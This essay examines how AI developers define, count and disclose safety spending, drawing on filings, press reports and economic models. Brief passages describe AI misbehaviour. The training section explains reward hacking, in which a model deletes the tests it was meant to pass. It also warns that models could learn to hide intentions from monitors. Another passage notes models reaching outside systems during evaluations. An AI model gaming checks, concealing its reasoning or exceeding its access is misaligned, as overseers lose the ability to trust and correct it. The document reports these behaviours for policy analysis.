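# Tracking and disclosing safety spending at AI developers

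## What counts as safety spending and what developers publish

Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power that an AI developer uses to reduce the harm its AI systems may cause. The large developers say they invest heavily in safety, but they publish little that would let an outsider check. There is also no agreed list of which activities count as safety spending.

An exchange in March 2026 shows the difficulty. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist, whose piece Mint carried, asked leading developers for staff figures, and they declined. The columnist then turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched public sources and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimates were too low but again gave no figures, and xAI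 did not reply. Anthropic, whose objection was the most specific, said that safety was "not siloed into one function". It also said that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for its own safety staff was well short of how many employees work mainly on making advanced AI less dangerous.

The objection that the count is too low may well be right, since a search of public job profiles will probably miss an engineer who spends half her week on safeguards for a coding product. But the objection implies some idea of what the count should have included, and the developers did not share that either. Judging such a dispute requires first settling which activities count as safety work, what unit to measure them in, and what total to compare them with.

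### Activities that may count

Six kinds of work come up most often. Alignment research is meant to make models pursue the goals people intend, and it overlaps with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Dangerous-capability testing checks whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Monitoring means watching models in use, including the AI agents that developers now run on their own systems. Security protects trained models from theft. Misuse prevention covers the filters, investigations and account bans that stop customers from doing harm with a product. Safety training teaches the model to refuse some requests and handle others carefully.

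Alignment research and dangerous-capability testing usually belong to a dedicated safety team, which works mainly on safety and has its own head and usually its own budget. Examples are OpenAI's Superalignment team, which launched in 2023 and lasted less than a year, and Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. Safety training is more often embedded safety work, which people in product or capability teams do alongside their other tasks, because the engineers who train a model to be helpful also train it to refuse harmful requests. Security usually belongs to a department that protects everything the company owns. Monitoring and misuse prevention can belong to a safety team, a product team or both. For example, a safety team may design a filter that a product team runs. This is a rule of thumb, and developers organise the work differently.

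Deciding where safety spending ends is harder than listing the activities it includes. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protections against theft. Those protections keep a powerful model from people who might misuse it, but they also guard the company's most valuable property. Alignment research is similar, since legitimate safety research can also advance capability, as the economist Li Gan points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The cost of such work is a joint cost, which can't be divided between the two purposes without adopting a convention. One possible convention is to count only the incremental cost, meaning what an activity costs beyond what it would have cost without its safety part. For Anthropic's security work, that might be the extra protections and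 the month of delay. A developer could also defend counting its whole security department, which would produce a much larger number.

Anthropic has come closest to publishing a working definition. In September 2026 the company proposed three regular disclosures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including how it allocates computing power. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of what the safety share covers. These examples leave some cases unclear, such as the monitoring of AI agents. The same set of measurements showed about 30,000 agents working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, where a monitor checks every action before it takes effect. Checking more than a billion agent decisions in a month takes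 computing power, which a developer could count as safety spending or as an ordinary cost of running agents.

### Money, staff and compute

Money is the only unit in which salaries, chips, contractors and outside grants can be added together, but the total depends on accounting choices. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI companies, includes pay in company shares when it breaks down their spending. Excluding that pay would reduce staff costs as a share of the total, even with the same number of staff.

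Staff figures are given either as a headcount or as full-time equivalents, which express staff time as a number of full-time workers. Two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one full-time equivalent. In a headcount, they count as zero if only full-time safety workers are included, and as two if everyone who does any safety work is included. Neither figure measures influence. According to the column in Mint, Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page document that sets out how its model Claude should behave, had one principal author. The columnist meant this as a criticism, but it also shows how much influence one person's work can have.

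Compute is the use of computer chips to train, test, monitor and run AI models. Developers can measure it in chip-hours, operations or money, and these measures can give different results. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, and an hour on one type is not equivalent to an hour on another. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company does not disclose the mix. Converting to dollars helps only partly, because capacity Anthropic buys at short notice typically costs more per unit than the rest.

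Compute has one advantage over staff time in that machines record its use. Cloud providers can see whether a job trains a model or runs a finished one, but the job's purpose is harder to determine. Capability research, which aims to make models more powerful or useful, runs on the same chips as safety research, and Gan treats telling the two apart as the harder problem in enforcing an allocation. Compute also undercounts safety research that depends mostly on people, a limit that Anthropic acknowledges, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

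Every safety percentage needs a denominator, the total it is a share of. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated that safety made up about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. It put the share at about 12 percent for the part of that research driven by AI. The company calls both estimates conservative.

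The 6 percent figure falls when safety spending is compared with a larger total. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If the July week resembled the six months before it, and a dollar bought the same amount of compute in every use, safety would have taken about $360 million. That is 4 percent of all compute spending and about 2 percent of the company's roughly $17 billion in operating costs. The 2 percent figure leaves out safety salaries. These estimates are rough and rest on a single week, but all three percentages describe the same safety work. The denominator also matters for OpenAI's 2023 pledge, whose 20 percent referred to the compute the company had secured by then.

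### Where safety staff sit and how their cost is counted

Anthropic's reply in March conflated two decisions that a developer can make separately. The first is whether safety staff work in a dedicated team or inside other teams. The second is whether to report the cost of safety as a separate figure or include it in a larger one without identifying it. For example, if ten engineers build a monitor for a coding agent, the developer can report their cost separately whether they work in a dedicated safety team or another team.

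| | The developer counts the cost | The developer does not count the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Dedicated team** | The ten work in a safety team with its own budget line, and the developer reports the total. | The ten work in a safety team, but the accounts show their pay under research and development, and their compute comes from a shared pool. |
| **Embedded work** | The ten work in the coding team and record how much of their time goes to the monitor. The shares add up to six full-time equivalents. | The ten work in the coding team, and nobody records how much of their time goes to the monitor. |

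A separate budget line is an amount that the developer sets aside and reports for safety alone. It offers limited protection by itself, because managers can publish the budget and later spend the money on something else. A ring-fenced budget is stricter because nobody may move the money to another use without a recorded decision. The usual tool for embedded work is tagging, which means marking each project or cost with the share that counts as safety and adding up the shares.

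Developers already provide examples of most of these arrangements. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a quantity of compute to a named team, which on paper was a dedicated team with a counted resource. In early 2026, Anthropic had a Safeguards Research Team but would not say how many safety staff it employed. Its September figure comes closest to counting embedded work, because the company labelled jobs across all its research compute, whichever team ran them, and added up those it considered safety work.

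When the columnist asked how many people work on safety, Anthropic described how it organises them but gave no number. Spreading safety work through the company does make the count harder, because someone has to judge the safety share of every mixed project. That could justify giving a range instead of a single figure, or publishing the rules behind an estimate, but it is a weak reason to give nothing. It became weaker six months later, when Anthropic produced an estimate for compute.

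### How a developer hands out compute

Salaried staff stay on a team for a year or more, but a developer can move compute between teams within a week, so its organisation chart shows little about which teams get compute.

OpenAI researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits" and access to technology before their projects can start, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 in an article that The Irish Times carried as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Ten current and former employees told the newspaper that the company had shifted resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. According to several people close to OpenAI, the company often refused requests from researchers working on other projects, or gave them too little compute to validate their research. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, asked for more computing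 power and staff to study how models could keep learning over time. Leadership turned him down, people close to him said, and he left in January.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of bottom-up projects.

Most of the newspaper's sources were anonymous, and their complaints concerned long-term research and the teams for video and image generation. None of them described a safety team losing compute. The nearest case is Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research and left for Anthropic. Two people familiar with her departure said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who grew attached to ChatGPT, but nobody in the report linked this to credits. If the report's sources are right, a safety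 team without its own compute would have to bring each project to the same executives who decide on the flagship product. Chen's reply does not show how such a team fares, because foundational research could include a great deal of safety work or almost none.

Each request in an application system presumably names a project and an amount, so a company that kept the requests could add up the amounts requested for safety. OpenAI has not published such a total.

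Anthropic describes a different arrangement in its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The filing, which Gan quotes, calls Anthropic's compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning that any unit can stand in for any other. The company divides this pool among research, model development, customers and internal use, and plans and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". This is sensible for a company that has long had more demand than chips, since capacity can go wherever the need is greatest.

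It also means that no chips are reserved for safety work. Safety's share can be calculated only by labeling jobs by purpose, and Gan described Anthropic's labels for the July week as a best effort. The 6 percent figure therefore comes from a special measurement of one week. Managers who assess compute as a single total would not ordinarily have such a figure, so they would not notice if it fell.

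### What company accounts show

Annual accounts are the most reliable figures available about an AI developer because they come with assurance, an independent professional's report on whether a published statement is correct. For most of the industry's history, the leading American start-ups did not have to publish them. Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October 2026 and runs to 335 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*.

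Tom's Hardware sorts Anthropic's spending into three main costs. Cost of revenue is what Anthropic pays to run Claude for paying customers. Research and development is mostly compute for training and research, plus internal use. Sales and marketing includes the cut that cloud resellers and other partners take. All three include compute, and Anthropic also reports a combined figure for compute and infrastructure, which was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of it. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

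None of the three categories is specifically for safety. An alignment researcher's salary and the chips for a dangerous-capability test presumably fall under research and development, while a filter that checks every customer's request may well fall under cost of revenue. Indirect evidence suggests that the filing has no safety figure anywhere else. Gan assumed a safety share of 5 percent in an economic model of how a developer divides its compute, and compared the model's assumed shares with Anthropic's own figures. The figure for paying customers comes from the S-1, but the one for safety comes from the company's September post. Gan concludes that AI developers do not yet keep the accounts that an audit of safety compute would need.

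A later version of the filing may add detail, though probably not on this point. The October version left blanks for total purchase commitments, a table of contractual obligations, third-quarter revenue and run-rate revenue. Companies normally fill in these blanks before they set a share price. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz also expects third-quarter results in the next amendment (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

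Some safety costs never become expenses. Besides the month's delay in training, Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models gained access to outside systems during evaluations. The Indian Express also reports the company's estimate that between 5 and 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of about $33 billion in revenue. Stricter enforcement would put some of that at risk, and the loss would appear in the accounts as lower revenue, which readers could not recognise as a safety cost. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety in the filing. If so, a published safety budget would only partly correct the impression, because it would leave out delays and lost customers.

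Before the S-1, outsiders had to compile such figures from other sources. Epoch AI did so for Anthropic and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose share offerings in January 2026 required them to publish detailed financial documents. The proportions below are calculated from Epoch AI's dollar figures.

| Share of total expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
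|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for running models | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (included above) | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The breakdown has no safety category for any of the three companies. Any safety spending is included in these rows, most of it probably under staff and research compute.

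Epoch AI called its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they relied on press reports of the company's own optimistic projections. According to the prospectus, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic's IPO filings*, operating expenses for 2025 were $12.65 billion, about 30 percent above Epoch AI's estimate. The compute figures were much closer, at $7.33 billion in the prospectus and $6.8 billion in Epoch AI's estimate. Even an outsider who knew Anthropic's exact safety spending would have overstated its share of expenses by almost a third if they had used Epoch AI's total, the best then available.

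OpenAI had not published a prospectus by late October 2026. It has filed confidentially and postponed its listing to next year. But the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and the company's costs at $34 billion, with close to half of those costs going to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. The payments to Microsoft do not show how much of that compute went to serving ChatGPT's users, training models or testing safety.

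## The case for a separate, published safety budget

People who want a separate safety budget start from the gap in these accounts. Inside the company, safety work also competes for chips and managers' attention with work that brings in revenue. An amount set aside in advance is harder to erode than a general promise, and publishing it lets outsiders see if it shrinks. Few writers make this whole argument. Some ask for a minimum share and others for a published figure. The economic theory that best supports them dates from 1991 and is not about AI.

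### A third of the research budget

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on large technology companies and government funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety and ethical use. The journal *Science* published the paper in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, as well as legal scholars and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

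Their main reason was that safety research is neglected, and they cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. They also argued that training bigger models with more computing power, which has greatly improved capabilities, won't solve safety problems. Safety therefore needs its own research and funding.

The paper lists what the money should cover. Part of the list is research that would make AI systems reliably safe:

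- overseeing models that can produce false but convincing output
- keeping their behaviour predictable in new situations
- understanding their inner workings
- reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect
- preparing for failures seen so far only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a model taking control of the process that rewards it during training

The rest would help governments and companies manage risk, or limit the damage when other measures fail. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities and for a model's tendency to use them, studies of risk in society at large, and defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological threats and influence campaigns.

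This list is broader than the examples Anthropic gave for its own safety share. A company that built tools to defend hospitals against AI-enabled hackers, for example, could count them toward the one-third share. Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent of research compute is therefore not directly comparable to the paper's 33 percent of research budgets. Still, the paper's figure is more than five times as large, and the definitions would have to differ greatly to account for the gap.

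The paper describes a third as comparable to what companies and funders spend on AI capabilities, but it doesn't say what the remaining third would pay for. If a company spent the other two-thirds on capability research, safety would receive half as much.

The paper also did not ask companies to publish the share they spend on safety. Stuart Russell, a co-author, said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024) that it "calls for strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct". That describes its proposals on audits, licensing and liability well, but the one-third share is worded as an appeal to companies. Without published accounts, outsiders could not tell which companies had followed it.

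### Minimum compute shares and open research

A company can claim to meet a minimum share by relabelling capability research as safety research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes a way to address this. The group forecasts AI development and wants the US government to be able to slow it. Under one of its four options, the government would require each leading company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. These example figures would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the split. A company could meet part of its safety share by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

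The group wants companies to publish the code and results of this safety research. It expects regulators to struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because the company knows far more about its own projects and most projects are probably a mixture of the two. Publication reduces what a company gains from cheating. If it spends its safety compute on a better training method and must publish that method, it bears the whole cost while its competitors benefit for free. The auditor then has the easier job of checking that the company published the work.

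Safety researchers learn most from experiments on the company's newest models and production code, which the company won't want to reveal. If the rules require too much disclosure, researchers may turn to older or simpler systems and produce less useful results. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a minimum safety budget of about 5 percent, a level at which the public would be "fine even if all of it were effectively spent on capabilities". Companies could withhold some code with advance approval, such as code that would reveal a model's design, and researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions. The government would raise the minimum to about 25 percent once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress.

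The authors call these ideas tentative and say they spent about a week on them. The percentages are also part of a plan to slow capability research, and the authors do not derive them from an estimate of how much safety research is needed. Their more general argument for using compute shares is that an auditor can check them and the same rule applies to every company. Having assessors judge how dangerous each company is could reward safety more precisely, but a government could more easily misuse that system to punish a company it disliked.

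This proposal would make the research public but give the amounts to auditors. The group separately suggests that companies could share their compute allocation with the public or third parties, but expects few to do so unilaterally because it would not help them compete.

### Quarterly figures for investors

*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes that developers disclose every quarter how much they spend on compute for each of five uses: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, safety work and inference. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns general patterns from very large amounts of data. Mid-training adapts it to particular subjects and tasks, and post-training shapes its behaviour, partly through human feedback. Inference means running the finished model.

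One argument for publishing a safety budget is that investors would use it to see what a company treats as important and how it balances new capabilities, safety and efficiency. If they believe that a neglected risk will later lead to a lawsuit or a lost customer, they may charge a careless company more for capital. Governments would not have to decide what percentage of spending should go to safety. The paper that makes this argument does not test whether investors would react this way, so this part of the case rests on comparisons with other industries.

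The paper's comparison with drug companies answers the common objection that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Merck, Novartis and Roche are among those spending between 27 and 50 percent of revenue on research and development, according to the paper. Drug companies report their research spending, trial methods and regulatory milestones while keeping their formulas protected. A quarterly total for safety compute would reveal less about an AI developer's methods than a trial report reveals about a drug, although a rival might learn something from a sudden rise in pre-training.

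The authors also worry about "safety washing", their term for companies that look safe on paper without becoming safer. They blame inconsistent measures for a similar problem in funds that invest by environmental and social criteria, and recommend standard definitions. Their own five categories need clearer definitions too. They describe audits and adversarial testing as part of post-training, but their proposed disclosure lists safety work separately. One company could report such tests under post-training and another under safety, so their figures would not be comparable.

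The requirements would be lighter for small companies, since compliance costs can wipe out a start-up's profit margin. That exception matters little for the developers discussed here, which already produce accounts for investors.

### Why measured work displaces unmeasured work

Competition is the usual explanation for why a developer might spend too little on safety. A second explanation, which would apply even to a company with no rivals, comes from *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. The paper models a worker with two tasks, one whose results the employer can measure well and one whose results it can measure badly or not at all. The employer pays a fixed wage and can add a bonus for whatever it can measure.

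Suppose an engineer builds a coding agent and also tests it for dangerous behaviour. Her manager can see whether the agent launched on time, but he can't easily see how thoroughly she tested it, because careful and careless testing may both find no problems, and the harm may appear a year later or never. On a fixed salary, she would spend, say, 30 hours a week on the launch and 10 on testing, because she takes pride in both.

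Now the manager offers a bonus for meeting the launch date. She earns money for extra hours on the launch but not for extra hours of testing. Both tasks also draw on the same time and energy, so testing feels harder to her after a longer day on the launch. Suppose each additional launch hour displaces half an hour of testing. If the bonus leads her to spend 8 more hours on the launch, her testing would fall from 10 hours to 6. If a larger bonus leads her to spend 20 more, she would stop testing. She cares about safety as much as she did before, but testing now takes time and energy away from work that earns her a bonus.

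An employer who understands this will offer a smaller bonus than one who thinks only about the launch. In simplified notation, the model's best bonus is

$$b = \frac{V_L - d \times V_S}{1 + n}$$

Here *b* is the bonus for an additional hour's worth of launch results, *V<sub>L</sub>* is what another launch hour is worth to the company, and *V<sub>S</sub>* is what another hour of testing is worth. The number of testing hours that each extra launch hour displaces is *d*, which is one half in the example. The term *n* is larger when luck affects launch dates more and when the engineer dislikes uncertain pay more. If *n* is zero, a launch hour is worth $100, and a testing hour is worth $120, then the best bonus is $40. It would be $100 if launch work displaced no testing. If a testing hour is worth $200 or more, the best bonus is zero, and the company should pay only a salary.

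Holmström and Milgrom applied the same reasoning to teachers. Paying them by test scores could draw their effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which tests measure poorly. A fixed salary could therefore be better than a bonus based on what schools can measure.

An AI developer may want to reward engineers strongly for meeting launch dates, which it can't do if it pays only a salary. In the model, an employer can solve this by giving the tasks to different people. If one engineer builds the agent and another tests it, a launch bonus can't pull the builder away from testing, because she doesn't do any. The company can reward her strongly for the launch and pay the tester a salary that doesn't depend on it. More generally, Holmström and Milgrom found that an employer should group hard-to-measure tasks in some jobs and easy-to-measure tasks in others.

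This is a good argument for a dedicated safety team, provided that its pay and promotions don't depend on launches. Such a team also needs resources that launch managers can't take, which a ring-fenced budget would provide. The same argument supports publishing the budget, with investors in the place of the employer and the company in the place of the worker. Investors can see a company's revenue and test scores but not how careful it is, so they reward it for the first two. A published safety budget would give them something to observe about its care.

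But a budget doesn't measure the quality of the safety work it funds. If investors rewarded a high safety percentage, a company could reach it with easy experiments that teach it little, for the same reason that the engineer gives up testing. The model also assumes that the two tasks compete. If building the agent teaches the engineer where it is likely to fail, more work on the launch could make her testing easier, and separating the jobs would lose that knowledge. We can't tell from the theory which effect is larger at an AI developer.

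### Where the extra compute comes from

A safety team with its own budget still needs chips that someone else was going to use. Gan builds his model around this point. The developer divides all its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so any extra compute for safety comes from customers or capability research.

Gan explicitly assumes a starting split of 50 percent of compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. The 5 percent is a share of all compute, so it isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent, which is a share of research compute.

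The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work. During this period, people may permanently lose control of AI. Gan sets the chance of this at 75 percent, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, and also runs the model with 25 percent. In the model, safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger. The results follow from these assumptions and are not estimates of the real risk.

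If the compute comes out of customers' share, they receive less service during the 18 months, but new capabilities arrive on schedule. If it comes out of capability research, every later advance is delayed. Safety researchers then have more time before the most dangerous models arrive, although the world also spends longer with each model before then. Customers lose in this case too, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when the research is finished.

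The table compares the two sources for moving one more percentage point of compute to safety, when safety already receives about 15 percent. Gan's index measures the resulting loss of customer service, with higher numbers meaning a greater loss.

| | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in reaching the end of the period | None | About 3 days |
| Reduction in danger | Baseline | 25% larger |
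| Cost if customers can use the freed chips at once | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Cost if they can't | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In the first cost scenario, a developer gives up less for a given reduction in danger by taking compute from customers, and in the second by taking it from capability research. The answer also depends on research's current share of compute, because losing one percentage point hardly slows the work when that share is large. Gan calculates that above 64 percent, research is the better source in either scenario. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so he concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. But that 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

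This conclusion depends partly on the assumption that safety starts with 5 percent of compute. In the main version of the model, taking compute for safety from customers is better than taking it from research once customers can use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the period ends. If safety starts with 18 percent, that threshold rises to 91.1 percent, which makes it more likely that the compute should come from research. Different assumptions about how much customers value additional service move the threshold even further.

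Gan's model gives a reason to publish more than a safety percentage. If a developer reported that safety had risen from 5 to 15 percent of its compute, readers would not know whether it had slowed its research or limited its customers' use. These choices have different drawbacks and effects on risk. The quarterly disclosure that Moreira Tomei and colleagues propose would show which choice the developer had made, because it reports training and inference alongside safety. Gan also assumes that the regulator can observe how the developer uses its compute and can enforce the split. Published accounts and audits would be needed to make this possible.

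### Is a fixed share arbitrary?

None of these sources bases its percentage on a measurement of how much safety research is needed. Bengio and colleagues justify a third mainly by comparison with capability spending, and the 25 percent minimum is given as an example. The right number probably varies by developer and by year.

Gan's results give this objection some support. In his main scenario, raising safety's share to a constant 14.8 percent by taking compute from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early, with the same total loss to customers, lowers it to 51 percent. The best schedule he tested begins with more than a third of all compute in safety and returns to 5 percent about halfway through the rise in capability. Early safety work does more good because its findings reduce all the danger that follows. The AI Futures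 Project admits that its own plan has a related weakness. Constant shares slow progress most while models are still relatively weak, but extra time would be worth more later.

Supporters can reply that a minimum share need not stay fixed. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure what models can do and adjust the shares accordingly. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the US think tank Institute for Progress, proposes thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff into wider use of existing AI or into safety research. This avoids setting a permanent percentage, but someone still has to set the thresholds.

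A share also grows with a developer's compute, unlike a fixed amount. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent provides twice as much safety compute after half a year. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was tied to compute already secured, so it would not have grown this way.

Gan also tested how much a regulator would lose by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works, using 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety research does not also advance capability, the fixed rule came within 0.28 percentage points of the best constant shares he could find with full knowledge. Where it does advance capability, the loss reached 5.9 points at his main budget. In this model, not knowing whether safety research also advances capability harms a fixed rule much more than not knowing how productive that research is, so the definition of safety spending matters at least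 as much as the percentage.

Arbitrariness is a much stronger objection to a legal minimum for safety spending than to publishing the figure, because a developer can report what it spent without anyone agreeing on what it should have spent.

### Can a developer offset a protected budget?

A ring-fenced budget protects the money inside it, which may be only part of what a company spends on safety. For example, a developer might have a published, ring-fenced budget of $60 million for a dedicated safety team and spend another $40 million on safety work in its product teams. If it raises the ring-fenced budget to $80 million, product managers might conclude that safety has enough money and cut their own safety spending to $20 million. The published budget would have grown by a third, but total safety spending would still be $100 million.

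This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A product manager whose performance depends on launches has an incentive to leave testing to a well-funded team elsewhere. The two-task model leads to the same prediction, because a published budget makes one part of safety spending visible and leaves the rest unmeasured. A company could also move existing projects into the protected budget and report an increase without doing any new work. Anthropic's single pool of compute would make either change easy.

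It is unknown whether developers do this. Finding out would require several years of figures for both dedicated and embedded safety work, which no leading developer publishes. NASA's safety funding, discussed later, provides a comparison from another field.

A company can offset only as much as it already spends on embedded safety work. In the example, product teams could cancel out at most $40 million of any increase. The same limit applies to the compute shares the AI Futures Project proposes. Safety took about 4 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, by the rough estimate given earlier. If the company moved all of that work into a protected share of 25 percent, it would still have to add about 21 percentage points. With a starting share of 5 percent, it would have to add about one. The low starting share limits the damage if companies misuse the safety compute,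 but it also lets them offset the largest fraction of the required share.

The government could make the count of safety spending complete by banning safety research outside the protected budget. The AI Futures Project mentions this approach for a separate rule that would restrict which models companies may use to automate research. Companies would have a published allocation of compute for safety, and the government would ban safety research on the rest. If regulators read the ban strictly, though, it could stop a product engineer from investigating a dangerous behaviour on the system where she found it.

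A less drastic remedy is to protect the dedicated budget and also publish an estimate of safety spending across the whole company. In the example, readers would see the protected budget rise from $60 million to $80 million while the total stayed at $100 million, and they could ask why. The estimate would depend on how the company divided the cost of mixed projects, but if it used the same method every year, readers could probably still tell if embedded work had been cut in half.

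## The case for spreading safety work across teams and judging results

A safety budget that covered only a dedicated team would make a developer that spreads safety work across many teams look careless. Anthropic raised this problem in March 2026, when it responded to an outside headcount by saying that safety was "not siloed into one function". That reply can support two claims, and a reader could accept the first but reject the second. The first is that the people who train models and design products should do much of the safety work themselves. The second is that outsiders should judge a developer by how safe its systems are, whatever it spends.

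### What developers have said

Google DeepMind gave a similar answer to the same columnist in Mint, describing "an extensive team contributing to it across the company". OpenAI replied that it had large and growing teams working on safety, but did not say where in the company they were. It had been clearer in April 2025, after the head of its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological attacks, stepped down. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the Preparedness team's work, while a single committee, the Safety Advisory Group, handled governance.

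Microsoft's position is harder to establish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which 12 developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Microsoft's document mentioned a role similar to an executive risk officer but did not describe it in detail. This role concerns who oversees risk, so it is not evidence that Microsoft prefers to embed safety work across teams.

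These short statements contain few reasons, but *How we think about safety and alignment* gives a fuller one. In it, OpenAI says it now expects AI to advance through a series of increasingly useful systems, with no single moment when everything changes. On that view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI uses this argument to justify releasing products gradually, but the argument also supports embedding safety work across teams, because the people who train and run the current system are the first to see how it fails.

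### Safety decisions made during training

Much of a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose an engineer asks a model to fix a program and gives full marks if all the program's tests pass. The model may delete the tests instead. If the grader rewards this, the model learns to cheat, which is called reward hacking. The engineer who wrote the task can close the loophole in an afternoon, but a safety team that first sees the finished model has to notice the cheating, trace it to one task among thousands, and ask for more training.

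OpenAI's guidelines for this stage, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, appeared in September 2026 and mostly cover decisions like the engineer's. The company recommends that developers use AI agents and human reviewers to clean up training data, and adjust graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also advises against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning could learn to hide its intentions from the people and programs that monitor it. Even if a safety team writes such a rule, the training team has to follow it in every run.

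OpenAI also wants senior leaders of a training run to be directly responsible for its safety argument and for the response to any incident, and would count this in their performance reviews, Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Under Holmström and Milgrom's theory, different people would handle launches and testing, whereas OpenAI's guidelines keep the tasks together and reward both. That should work for incidents, which managers can see, but less well for careful testing that finds nothing.

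### Warnings that come late or go unheeded

A dedicated safety team often has to persuade someone else to act. When Jan Leike left as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024, he said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble*). His team had its own leaders and a public promise of compute, but by his account safety still did not have enough weight in the company.

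The same year, members of OpenAI's safety staff told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, into one week to meet a launch date. One said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Futurism's *Whistleblowers Say OpenAI Broke Promise to Rigorously Test AI for Danger* also reports that the company denied cutting corners. An anonymous member of the Preparedness team agreed that the testing had been squeezed but said that practice runs had left enough time. Supporters of embedding safety work across teams would say that testing at the end of development was bound to conflict with the launch date.

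OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was building in alignment and security safeguards earlier in development, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A month earlier, the company reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model built for long tasks had failed during staff use in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited use. The company's account is good evidence that some problems appear only when people use a model for real work.

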